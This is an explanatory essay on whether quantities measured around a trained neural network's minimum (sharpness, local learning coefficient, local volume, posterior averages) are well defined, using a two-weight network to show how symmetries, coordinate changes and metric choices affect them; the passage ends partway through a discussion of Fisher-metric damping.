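# Whether loss-landscape quantities local to a trained solution are well defined

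## What is measured around a trained solution, and when is the measurement well defined?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them to lower the loss, a score for how badly the network predicts. The loss as a function of all the parameters is called the loss landscape, and training stops somewhere low in it. Researchers then study the region around that point, including how steeply the loss climbs, how much nearby volume has nearly the same loss, and how networks with similar parameters behave. They have used these measurements to explain why some networks do well on new data, to follow the stages of training, and to quantify how complex a trained network is. It is less clear that the measurements have definite values, because most of them depend on the coordinates used for the parameters, how far from the solution one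 measures, or the program used to measure.

### Loss, curvature and degenerate minima

The training loss Lₙ is the average over the n training examples. The population loss L is the average over the distribution those examples came from, which nobody can compute exactly for real data. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) write both as negative log-likelihoods, a form that includes squared error and cross-entropy. Definitions usually concern L, but experiments have to use Lₙ instead.

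A minimum is a parameter setting w* where no nearby setting has lower loss. The standard description of the loss near w* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions. When every eigenvalue is positive, the loss near w* is bowl-shaped and the Hessian determines the shape of the bowl. When some eigenvalues are zero, the minimum is degenerate, and curvature alone doesn't determine how the loss behaves nearby. Along a direction with zero eigenvalue, the loss may be constant or may grow as the fourth power of the distance from w*.

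Neural networks are normally degenerate. A continuous symmetry is a smooth way of changing the weights without changing the loss. In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) explain that every such symmetry produces a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum. They also trained a small image classifier with 410,880 weights. After they rescaled the inputs, a linear comparison model predicted about 900 strongly curved directions, and the first 5,000 eigenvectors of the trained network's Hessian covered 95% of them. That leaves some 400,000 directions almost flat. The mathematics of degenerate minima depends on eigenvalues that are exactly zero, but most of these are only very small, because the network's ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, slightly break most of the symmetries.

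One more idea comes from Bayesian statistics. A posterior assigns a probability density to every parameter setting, higher where the training loss is lower. A local posterior adds a penalty for distance from the trained solution. Lau and colleagues use the form

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ).

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the localization strength γ sets how tightly it stays near w*. Much earlier work on sampling from neural-network posteriors was about whether a sampler visits enough different minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, argue for studying the region around a single minimum, partly because existing convergence guarantees for the whole landscape rely on assumptions that degenerate landscapes tend to violate.

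### Flat minima and description length

Interest in the region around a trained solution goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's conference paper *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and their longer journal article *Flat Minima* (1997). They argued that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one, because its weights can be stated to fewer digits without ruining the fit. Under minimum description length, the principle of choosing the hypothesis with the shortest encoding, a short description goes with good performance on new data.

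To quantify this, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose a tolerable error and drew a box around the weights. Each edge has half-length Δw, the distance that weight can move, with all the others moving too, before the error exceeds the tolerance. The sum of −log Δw over all the weights is the number of bits needed to describe them. The result depends on the chosen tolerance and on the decision to align the box's edges with the weight axes. A long valley that runs diagonally to the axes gets a small box, even if the valley is large.

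The argument is still used, though with reservations. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) treats broad minima as one of several partial explanations of why networks with millions of parameters predict well. Lau and colleagues start from nearly the same count of bits. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in a ball around w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Specifying that set takes −log₂(V(ε)/volume of the ball) bits. They point out that this count changes with ε and so "has no intrinsic meaning". They instead look at how fast it grows as ε shrinks.

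### Four families of quantity

Sharpness is the oldest family of measurements and the least uniformly defined. It may mean the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace), or the largest rise in loss within a ball of some radius. In *On the geometry of flat minima*, Josz (2025) reviews the proposed definitions, finds no agreement on one, and adds another based on the maximal variation of the loss around a point.

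The local learning coefficient (LLC, or λ) is the exponent with which V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero. Informally, it is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small tolerance ε. For a bowl in d dimensions it is d/2, whatever the curvature. Degenerate minima have lower values. Lau and colleagues give the example of w₁²w₂⁴, which has exponent ¼, compared with 1 for w₁² + w₂².

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates local volume, the volume of a neighbourhood around a trained network called the anchor. The neighbourhood contains every point that can be reached from the anchor along a straight line before a chosen function exceeds a threshold. This function can be the loss, for example, or the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the anchor's. The volume depends on the function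 and on how different parts of parameter space are weighted. If they are weighted by the distribution that initializes training, the local volume is the probability that a random initialization falls in the neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, and a threshold of 0.01 nats, the paper estimates this probability at one in 10 to the power 360 million. It uses the negative logarithm of the probability as a measure of the network's information content.

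A local-posterior average is the average of some function of the network over a local posterior. Much recent work uses susceptibilities, which *Patterning* (2026) defines as the rate at which such an average responds to a shift in the data. It computes a susceptibility as a covariance, which avoids sampling again under the shifted data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computed one for each attention head of a three-million-parameter model, token by token. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) samples around reward models (networks that score answers) built on language models such as Gemma 2 9B. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary training steps so that the parameters keep moving around the solution instead of settling. The usual estimator of the LLC is also based on a local-posterior average, since it is nβ times the average excess loss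 under the local posterior.

"Local complexity" here means either the LLC or a negative log volume. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) uses the term for the density, near the data, of the regions of input space on which the network is linear. That quantity describes input space, with the parameters held nearly fixed.

### A network with two weights

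Most of the difficulties already appear in a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the correct output equals the input, and the inputs have mean square 1, half the mean squared error is

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss is zero on the hyperbola ab = 1, and every point on it computes the same function, whose output equals its input. Moving from (a, b) to (ca, b/c) changes both weights but not the function, so this is a function-preserving symmetry.

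At a minimum, the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalue is 0 along the curve and a² + b² across it. The non-zero eigenvalue is 2 at the point (1, 1) and just over 100 at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues (2017) based a well-known objection to sharpness on rescalings like the one that connects these two points. In *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) analyze the same network with any number m of weights in a row. The Hessian at a minimum still has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and the other m − 1 directions run along the set of minima.

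For a given positive a, the values of b that keep the loss at most ε form an interval of width 2√(2ε)/a. The resulting strip gets thinner as a grows, but its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2√(2ε) ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Josz uses this network, up to the factor ½, as the simplest case in which low-loss sets have infinite volume. Inside a small disc around any one minimum, the low-loss area is finite and shrinks in proportion to √ε. The exponent of ε is therefore ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), whereas it would be 1 for a bowl in two dimensions.

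The example is kinder than a real network in one respect, because its symmetry is exact.

### Five tests

For someone measuring a network, a quantity local to a trained solution is well defined if it exists, does not depend on arbitrary choices, is unchanged by coordinate changes and symmetries, can be estimated in practice, and gives consistent results when measured repeatedly. A quantity may meet only some of these conditions.

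The Hessian does not always exist at a minimum. Josz gives a three-parameter ReLU network whose loss has a gradient at every minimum but no Hessian at some of them, because the curvature differs on either side of a line. Scherlis and Belrose found neighbourhoods of infinite volume, like the strip above, in practice. For instance, certain pixels were never used in the images of a digit dataset, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value.

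Whether a choice is arbitrary depends on the purpose. An engineer who is about to round the weights to eight bits knows how large the disturbance will be, and a tolerance matched to it is no more arbitrary than the rounding. Someone who wants to know which of two networks is simpler has no known disturbance to match. Some choices are also easy to overlook. Scherlis and Belrose note that an earlier definition of a basin, as the points "in a neighborhood of the minimizer" with loss below a cutoff, never specified the neighbourhood. The choice of formula matters too. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) compares two measures on products of matrices. Under a scaled trace, the flat minima are exactly the balanced ones, in which the layers contribute equally to the product, but under the largest eigenvalue, a flat minimum need not be balanced.

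Changes of coordinates and symmetries both preserve the function a network computes, but a change of coordinates only relabels the weights, while a symmetry moves to different ones. In the two-weight network, writing a = eᵘ and b = eᵛ is a change of coordinates, and going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is a symmetry. Both can change sharpness. In the original coordinates, the symmetry raises the non-zero eigenvalue from 2 to about 100, but in the new coordinates that eigenvalue is 2 at every minimum with positive weights. The number of zero eigenvalues at a minimum stays the same under any smooth and invertible change of coordinates.

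A quantity can be well defined but hard to estimate. The simplest estimator of local volume picks random directions, measures how far the neighbourhood extends along each, and averages a high power of the distance. It is unbiased, but Scherlis and Belrose report that, with high probability, its result is millions of orders of magnitude too small, because a sample will miss the few rare directions that account for nearly all the volume. Estimates of the LLC are hard to check because there is usually no exact value to compare them with. Exact values are available for deep linear networks, which have no non-linear units, and Hitchcock and Hoogland built their benchmark on those.

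Agreement between repeated measurements is weaker evidence when they share a consistent bias. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) tracked five training runs of a small digit classifier with a measure based on how much the loss varies under local sampling. The raw measure fell in all five runs between epochs 40 and 100. But about 77.5% of its value at epoch 40 was noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. After Cai subtracted that noise, the measure dipped in mid-training and then rose in all five runs.

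### Three levels

Arguments about these quantities often go wrong by mixing three levels. The limiting definition describes what happens as the tolerance goes to zero or the data to infinity. The finite-scale quantity has a value only once someone has stated a tolerance, temperature or region size. The estimate is what a program returns after a finite run. Cai keeps these levels apart and adds one more for the particular path that the sampler took.

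Finite-scale values can differ from their limits even in toy cases. For the loss u²v², the limiting exponent is ½, but at nβ = 10,000 the finite-scale value that Cai's method is meant to estimate is below ½, so an estimate of exactly ½ would be wrong. Two formulas for the LLC can also disagree in sign. One uses the average excess loss under the local posterior, and the other uses the variance of the loss. At a proper minimum, under suitable conditions, both tend to λ. On a slope with no curvature, Cai calculates that they give values of equal size, the average-based one negative and the variance-based one positive, and that the size depends on the localization.

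Sharpness has the same three levels, although it looks like a property of a single point. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated Hessian spectra for language models of up to 100 billion parameters. A Hessian of that size is too large to write out, so they shift the weights a small step each way along a direction and compare the gradients. The difference gives curvature averaged over the segment between the two shifted points. They recommend a step of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.1 in the coarser bfloat16 format, so the scale of the measurement depends partly on the number format.

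| Family | Limiting definition | Finite-scale quantity | Computed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Hessian eigenvalues at w* | Rise in loss, or average curvature, over a stated distance | Output of an iterative eigenvalue routine on a sample of data |
| LLC | Exponent of V(ε) as ε → 0 | Scaled excess loss at stated nβ and γ | Average over an SGLD run |
| Local volume | None needed | Size of the region within a stated tolerance, cost and weighting | Average over random directions |
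| Local-posterior averages | None needed | Average at stated nβ and γ | Average over an SGLD run |

A result at one level does not carry over to the next without further argument. For example, a proof that the limiting exponent does not depend on the choice of coordinates does not establish the same for the local posterior, because the posterior's penalty ‖w − w*‖² is the squared Euclidean distance in whatever coordinates the code uses.

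## Can sharpness change while the network computes the same function?

Sharpness can grow without limit while the function stays exactly the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues gave two arguments for this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), when several groups were attributing good performance on new data to the flatness of the minima that training finds. One argument relies on moving the weights along a symmetry of the network, and the other on describing the same weights in new coordinates. A later reply from geometry answers the coordinate argument but not the symmetry argument.

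### Rescaling two layers

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by any positive factor α multiplies its output by α. So if a layer of ReLU units sits between two weight matrices, θ₁ and θ₂, multiplying θ₁ by α and dividing θ₂ by α leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. If the first layer has biases, they must also be multiplied by α. In the two-weight network, the move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is this rescaling with α = 10.

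Because the function doesn't change, L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α). Differentiating both sides twice gives the Hessian at the new point:

H(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = D · H(θ₁, θ₂) · D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight. The rescaling divides curvature within the first layer by α², multiplies curvature within the second layer by α², and leaves the terms that couple the layers alone. In the two-weight network, this turns a Hessian whose entries are all 1 into one with rows (0.01, 1) and (1, 100), so the non-zero eigenvalue, a² + b², goes from 2 to 100.01.

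In general, the Hessian at a minimum has no negative eigenvalues, so unless it is zero it has some positive diagonal entry γ. Suppose γ belongs to a first-layer weight. Rescaling turns it into γ/α², and the largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so choosing α smaller than √(γ/M) pushes that eigenvalue past any given bound M. If γ belongs to a second-layer weight, a large enough α has the same effect. The trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, so it also grows without limit.

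Because a single steep direction may matter little in a valley that is wide in all the others, Dinh and colleagues extended the argument to deeper networks. They shrink every layer except the smallest and enlarge the smallest to compensate. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, this rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen bound. They conjecture that in thin, deep networks this could be most of the eigenvalues. In the two-weight network r and n are both 1, so the extension doesn't guarantee any large eigenvalues, although the simpler result still applies.

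Measuring the rise in loss over a finite distance doesn't help either. Keskar and colleagues proposed measuring, up to a normalization, the largest rise within a ball of fixed radius. But rescaling can shrink a layer's weights until the ball includes a point where they are all zero and the network's output is constant. With a radius of 0.1, the loss in the two-weight network rises by at most about 0.011 around (1, 1), but by about 0.5 around (10, 0.1), where the ball reaches b = 0. Dinh and colleagues did not find a similar counterexample for a version of the measure that searches only a random subspace.

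Rescaling can always make a minimum sharper, but there may be a limit to how much it can flatten one. On the curve ab = 1, the sum a² + b² is never below 2, so no point is flatter than (1, 1). *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes a related limit on how much rescaling can even out the curvature of a two-layer ReLU network. Rescaling has little effect when the coupling terms that it leaves unchanged dominate the extreme eigenvalues.

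The theorem is about which minima exist and does not show that training reaches the sharp ones. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima training finds, those that do well on new data tend to be flatter. Their result refutes the claim that a flatter minimum is always better, but the claim could still be true of the minima that one training procedure reaches.

### Which symmetries matter

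In networks without ReLU units, too, some parameter changes leave the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these changes by architecture. In a transformer, the attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the second. The same is true of the value and output matrices of each attention head.

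Many language models also contain scale vectors, which multiply signals coordinate by coordinate. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) analyzes them with a simple quadratic loss and finds a separate two-by-two Hessian block for each coordinate. For a coordinate whose target product is 1, the block at a minimum of the loss is the Hessian of the two-weight network.

Some symmetries leave sharpness unchanged. Swapping two hidden units only reorders the axes, and flipping signs in a network of tanh units only reflects them, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian stay the same. Symmetries that stretch some directions and compress others can change sharpness even though the network computes the same function.

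### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues' other argument needs no symmetry and applies to any model. Write the weights as θ = g(η), where g is smooth and invertible, and treat η as the parameters. At a minimum, the Hessian in the new coordinates is

(∇g)ᵀ · H · (∇g),

where ∇g is the matrix of first derivatives of g. A suitable g can therefore turn sharp minima into flat ones. The paper illustrates this with a one-dimensional loss curve whose minima all have roughly the same curvature. Stretching the axis around one of them makes it flatter than its neighbours, although each network still computes what it did before. In higher dimensions, the paper constructs a transformation that acts only inside a ball around a chosen minimum. Applying it to one minimum after another can rearrange their order of flatness.

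Coordinate changes used in ordinary training can also change sharpness. Weight normalization writes a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖, so that training adjusts the length s separately from the direction of v. The length of v then doesn't affect the function the network computes, but multiplying v by α divides the curvature with respect to v by α². Rescaling v can therefore make that curvature arbitrarily small or large.

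Dinh and colleagues considered measuring how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input instead of the weights. This measure has the same problem, because standardizing the inputs changes the size of the response. They conclude that flatness can't be separated from the model's particular parametrization.

### Transforming the metric with the coordinates

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply that the coordinate argument leaves out how the rule for measuring distance changes. Sharpness compares a rise in loss with a distance, and new coordinates also change the numbers that express distance. The rule is the metric, a matrix G that gives a small step v the squared length vᵀGv. Programs normally use Euclidean distance, for which G is the identity matrix I. Since multiplying by I does nothing, people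 leave it out and then forget to transform it when they change coordinates.

Let ψ be the new coordinates and J the matrix of derivatives of ψ with respect to θ. At a minimum, both matrices follow the same rule:

H′ = J⁻ᵀ H J⁻¹  and  G′ = J⁻ᵀ G J⁻¹.

The determinant of H alone changes by a factor of 1/(det J)². The metric-corrected Hessian is G⁻¹H, and in the new coordinates it becomes

(G′)⁻¹H′ = J G⁻¹ Jᵀ J⁻ᵀ H J⁻¹ = J (G⁻¹H) J⁻¹.

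The determinant of this product is det J · det(G⁻¹H) / det J, which equals det(G⁻¹H). The trace is also unchanged, because tr(AB) = tr(BA) lets us move J⁻¹ to the front, where it cancels J. The eigenvalues are the same too, because if v is an eigenvector of G⁻¹H, then Jv is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue.

Kristiadi and colleagues give the example of the loss Σθᵢ², whose Hessian is 2I. In the coordinates ψ = 3θ, the Hessian becomes (2/9)I, so the minimum seems nine times flatter. But the metric also changes, from I to I/9, and dividing the new Hessian by the new metric gives 2I again.

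A better test uses the logarithmic coordinates u = ln a and v = ln b, in which (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally sharp. In these coordinates, every entry of the two-weight Hessian at a minimum is 1, and the Euclidean metric of the original coordinates becomes a diagonal matrix with entries a² and b². The corrected Hessian then has trace 1/a² + 1/b², which equals a² + b² because ab = 1. At (10, 0.1) this is 100.01, the same as in the original coordinates. The determinant is less useful because it is zero at every minimum of this network in any coordinates.

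Kristiadi and colleagues also showed that, without the correction, rewriting a network can change a model-selection score that combines the training loss with the log-determinant of the Hessian. One trained network scored −212.7, and the same network rewritten with weight normalization scored −227.1. The loss term was −143.4 both times.

The simple rule for H holds only where the gradient is zero. Elsewhere the geometric Hessian needs extra terms, which ordinary automatic differentiation leaves out. Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, so the choice of coordinates can still slightly affect the result at a real checkpoint, even after a correction for the metric.

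### Two points in one coordinate system

Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish changes of coordinates from symmetries and leave symmetries to future work. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are expressed in the same coordinates, so the Euclidean metric G is I at both. G⁻¹H therefore equals H, and its non-zero eigenvalue is still 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

| Coordinates | Metric | Non-zero eigenvalue at (1, 1) | Non-zero eigenvalue at (10, 0.1) |
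|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Euclidean | 2 | 100.01 |
| ln a, ln b | Euclidean metric of a, b, transformed | 2 | 100.01 |
| ln a, ln b | Euclidean metric of ln a, ln b | 2 | 2 |

Symmetric points are guaranteed to have the same sharpness only if the symmetry preserves lengths under the metric. Swapping two hidden units preserves Euclidean length, but rescaling does not, because multiplying a by 10 also turns a step of 0.01 in a into a step of 0.1.

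The last row of the table uses a metric that passes this test, since it measures each weight's change in proportion to its size. But the reply contains no reason to prefer that metric. Kristiadi and colleagues stress that any metric gives coordinate-independent results if people transform it properly. Even if two people both do so, one who starts with Euclidean distance on a and b will get 100.01 at the second point, while one who starts with Euclidean distance on the logarithms of a and b will get 2. So the reply shows how to keep a convention after choosing it, but people still need to state which convention they chose, as Dinh and colleagues demand.

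Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the optimizer implies a metric. Plain gradient descent implies Euclidean distance, while Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each weight, implies a metric built from squared gradients. When they included the metric, they found that Adam reached much sharper minima than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). But this comparison uses a different metric for each optimizer, so some of the difference may come from the metrics.

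Authors still confuse symmetries with changes of coordinates. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses "reparametrization" for a symmetry, a map that sends each parameter setting to another with the same function. Using layer rescaling as the example, it concludes that such maps can make the trace of the Hessian arbitrarily large or small, but in the two-weight network the trace cannot fall below 2.

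Adaptive, relative and Riemannian versions of sharpness try to remove the effect of symmetry. Two 2026 papers instead treat all symmetric copies of a network as a single point: Dong and Cheng's *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* and Miyagawa's *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*. Removing layer rescaling alone may not be enough, because it is only one of the ways different weights can give the same function (*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, 2026). For example, Zhao and colleagues point out that a ReLU unit with input weight 0 never switches on whether its bias is 0 or −1, so both settings give the same function, though neither rescaling nor reordering connects them.

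### Comparing two models

Two models can compute the same function even if one is 50 times sharper than the other, and this difference can arise without any rescaling. When gradient descent takes very small steps on the two-weight network, the rates of change of a and b are −(ab − 1)b and −(ab − 1)a, so a² − b² stays constant during training. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), with sharpness 2. A run that starts at (10, 0) ends near (10, 0.1), with sharpness about 100. Both runs learn the same function from the same data, and the difference in sharpness comes entirely from their starting points.

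Noise in training can remove this dependence on the starting point, but the sharpness then depends on the data. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) studies an exactly solvable model in which SGD settles at a sharpness that depends on the data and the label noise, not on the initialization. Larger labels can make the solution sharper. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) finds that SGD reaches the flattest solution of a two-layer linear network when the noise is balanced across the outputs, but that unbalanced noise can lead to arbitrarily high sharpness. Two models trained on different data may therefore differ in sharpness partly because one set of labels was noisier.

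Some flatness measures change when the same classifier's weights are written in an equivalent form. A softmax classifier turns a score for each class into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every row of its weight matrix changes neither the predictions nor the Hessian. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines a flatness measure that also contains the squared size of the weights, which this shift does change. Shifting the rows so that one class's row is zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles the measure on average over the choice of class, compared with centring the rows so that they average to zero. Across five image classifiers and ten choices of class, the ratio was between 1.94 and 2.05. Without any deliberate shift, the measure for the same classifiers began only 10 to 12 percent above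 the centred value, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, moved it closer. Real training may therefore stay well away from the extreme cases, but this has to be checked for each symmetry.

Raw sharpness is still the right measure for questions about the weights themselves. If an engineer adds noise of the same absolute size to every weight, the loss will rise more for the network at (10, 0.1) than for the one at (1, 1). For claims about which function is simpler or will do better on new data, it is fairer to put both models into a common form before comparing them. One could rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, or report the lowest sharpness among all the symmetric copies. Either method gives 2 for both points here. This is harder in a large transformer, which has many more symmetries to remove.

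### Following one model through training

Dinh and colleagues' coordinate argument does not apply within a single training run, because the code fixes the coordinates. Raw sharpness also limits the learning rate, because gradient descent becomes unstable along a direction when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. In the two-weight network, the limit is 1 near (1, 1) and about 0.02 near (10, 0.1). A quantity that describes how gradient descent behaves should therefore differ between the two points.

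Sharpness can change during training while the network computes the same function. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) studies linear networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Their minima form a continuous set on which the network projects the data onto its principal components, the directions of greatest variation. SGD drifts along this set toward larger scales, and the Hessian's curvature rises until it reaches the limit of stability. Another measure, batch sharpness, decreases as the overall scale grows, so whether the model appears to become sharper or flatter depends on the measure used. For Gaussian data and a balanced initialization, the paper proves that a simplified version of batch sharpness falls steadily while the Hessian's curvature rises.

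One way to check a trend in sharpness is to put every checkpoint into the same balanced form and measure sharpness again. If the trend disappears, the weights were only moving along a symmetry. If it remains, the function may have changed, or the weights may have moved along a symmetry that the balancing did not remove. Comparing the outputs of successive checkpoints can help distinguish these two cases.

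## Do the corrected versions of sharpness measure something stable?

Because rescaling changes raw sharpness without changing the function, several groups have redefined sharpness so that rescaled copies of a network get the same value. A measure can meet this requirement without predicting how well a network does on new data, and vice versa. Algebra is enough to check the requirement, but testing the prediction takes many trained models.

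### Perturbing each weight in proportion to its size

Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021. Raw sharpness lets every weight move by the same absolute amount, while adaptive sharpness lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define the worst-case version with radius ρ as

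S_max = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division is weight by weight. The average-case version draws each δᵢ from a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| and takes the mean rise in loss.

If a symmetry multiplies each weight by some factor, it multiplies the permitted perturbations by the same factors. The perturbed networks therefore compute the same functions, so neither corrected version of sharpness changes. In the two-weight network, a perturbation takes a to a(1 + s) and b to b(1 + t). At a minimum, the perturbed loss is ½(s + t + st)², which does not depend on a or b. With ρ = 0.1, the largest rise is about 0.011 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), whereas the raw measure gave about 0.011 at the first point and 0.5 at the second.

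For a small radius ρ, the worst-case rise in loss at a minimum is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. On the curve ab = 1 these entries are b²a², ab, ab and a²b², which all equal 1, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at every point. This is also the Hessian in the coordinates ln a and ln b. Adaptive sharpness therefore uses one of the conventions from the previous section, in which distance means proportional change.

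The proof covers only symmetries that multiply weights one at a time. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that these include the rescalings created by normalization layers and the exchange of scale between an attention head's query and key matrices. But an attention head also permits any invertible matrix in place of a single scale factor, which mixes weights together. Take a head with two query weights q and two key weights k, whose score should be 1:

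L = ½(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ − 1)².

At a minimum of the loss, the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is 2(q₁²k₁² + q₂²k₂²). This is 2 when q and k are both (1, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees leaves the score at 1 but reduces the eigenvalue to 1. Raw sharpness is the same before and after the rotation, so the correction for rescaling has introduced a dependence on rotation. With q = (1, 1) and k = (3, −2), the score is still 1 but the eigenvalue is 26, and larger entries of opposite sign in k can raise it without limit.

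Adaptive sharpness has two other problems, both unrelated to symmetry. First, once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its output scores by a large constant makes it more confident and drives both the loss and adaptive sharpness towards zero, without changing any predicted class. Normalizing the scores removes this effect. Second, the eigenvalue formula holds only where the gradient is zero. Where it isn't, the worst-case increase in loss within a small radius depends mostly on the gradient, so at a checkpoint saved before training has converged, adaptive sharpness may be measuring the gradient instead of curvature.

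### Multiplying curvature by weight size

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, multiplied a layer's largest Hessian eigenvalue by the squared norm of its weights. Rescaling the layer by α multiplies the squared norm by α² and divides the eigenvalue by α², so the product stays the same. It can still change when someone rescales a single neuron. The group's next measure, from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, handles most of those cases too:

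κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · tr(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of rows s and t.

Here wₛ is a row of one layer's weight matrix, and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. Despite the name "relative flatness", a larger κ means a sharper minimum. In the two-weight network each layer has one weight, so at every minimum κ is b²a² = 1 for the second layer and a²b² = 1 for the first.

The formula comes from an argument about features, the numbers a layer receives from the layers before it. Changing the weights from w to w + wA has the same effect as changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ, so if the loss is flat in the weights, it is insensitive to small changes in the features. If such changes would not alter the correct label, the training examples represent the data well, and the weights are at a local minimum, then the gap between test and training loss is at most about δ²κ/(2m),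 where δ is the relative size of the feature changes and m is the number of features. When Petzka and colleagues moved the classes of a synthetic dataset so close together that small changes did alter labels, κ stopped correlating with the gap.

κ describes one layer, so the choice of layer matters. It also changes when someone rescales the individual neurons that produce the layer's features, unless those features are first standardized. In linear regression with squared loss the Hessian doesn't depend on the weights at all, and κ reduces to a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty used in ridge regression. Differences in κ between two such models come entirely from the size of their weights.

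Early evidence suggested that the corrected measures predict generalization well. In their 2019 experiments, Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset in 16 setups, nine times each. The trace-based version of their measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization error. When they randomly rescaled the trained networks, this correlation did not change, while the correlation for Hessian-only measures almost disappeared. The later paper compared 110 LeNet5 minima and found that κ correlated with the generalization gap more strongly than the raw trace, the weight norm or two other measures. One of those two, the Fisher–Rao norm, is also invariant to rescaling but had the weakest correlation of all.

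### The Fisher metric

The Fisher information matrix measures how quickly a model's predicted probabilities change as its weights move:

G = E[∇log p(y|x, w) ∇log p(y|x, w)ᵀ],

with y drawn from the model's own predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* defines sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H). With a Euclidean metric, this kind of correction handled changes of coordinates but not symmetries. The Fisher metric handles both, because G depends on the weights only through the predictions. Moving to a symmetric copy transforms G in the same way as H, and the changes cancel in the trace.

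The cancellation requires G to have an inverse. If the predictions don't change to first order when the weights move in some direction v, then v·∇log p is zero for every input and output, so Gv = 0 and G is singular. Every continuous symmetry provides such a direction. Too little data can also make G singular. When G is computed on n inputs with K outputs each, its rank is at most nK, so it is singular if the network has more than nK weights, as an overparameterized network can. The paper assumes that G is positive definite near every minimum, but this is never true of the ReLU networks in its experiments, because they have rescaling symmetries.

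If we model the two-weight network's squared error as coming from Gaussian noise with variance 1, G at a minimum equals the Hessian, which has no inverse. Defining sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a Fisher ball, δᵀGδ ≤ ρ², also fails. At (1, 1), steps along (1, −1) have Fisher length zero, so the ball is unbounded in that direction. The step t(1, −1) raises the loss to ½t⁴, so the largest rise is infinite for any radius.

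The usual remedy is damping, which replaces G with G + λI. The added term is a multiple of the Euclidean metric, so damping brings back the dependence that the Fisher matrix was meant to remove. In the two-weight network the damped trace is

(a² + b²)/(a² + b² + λ).

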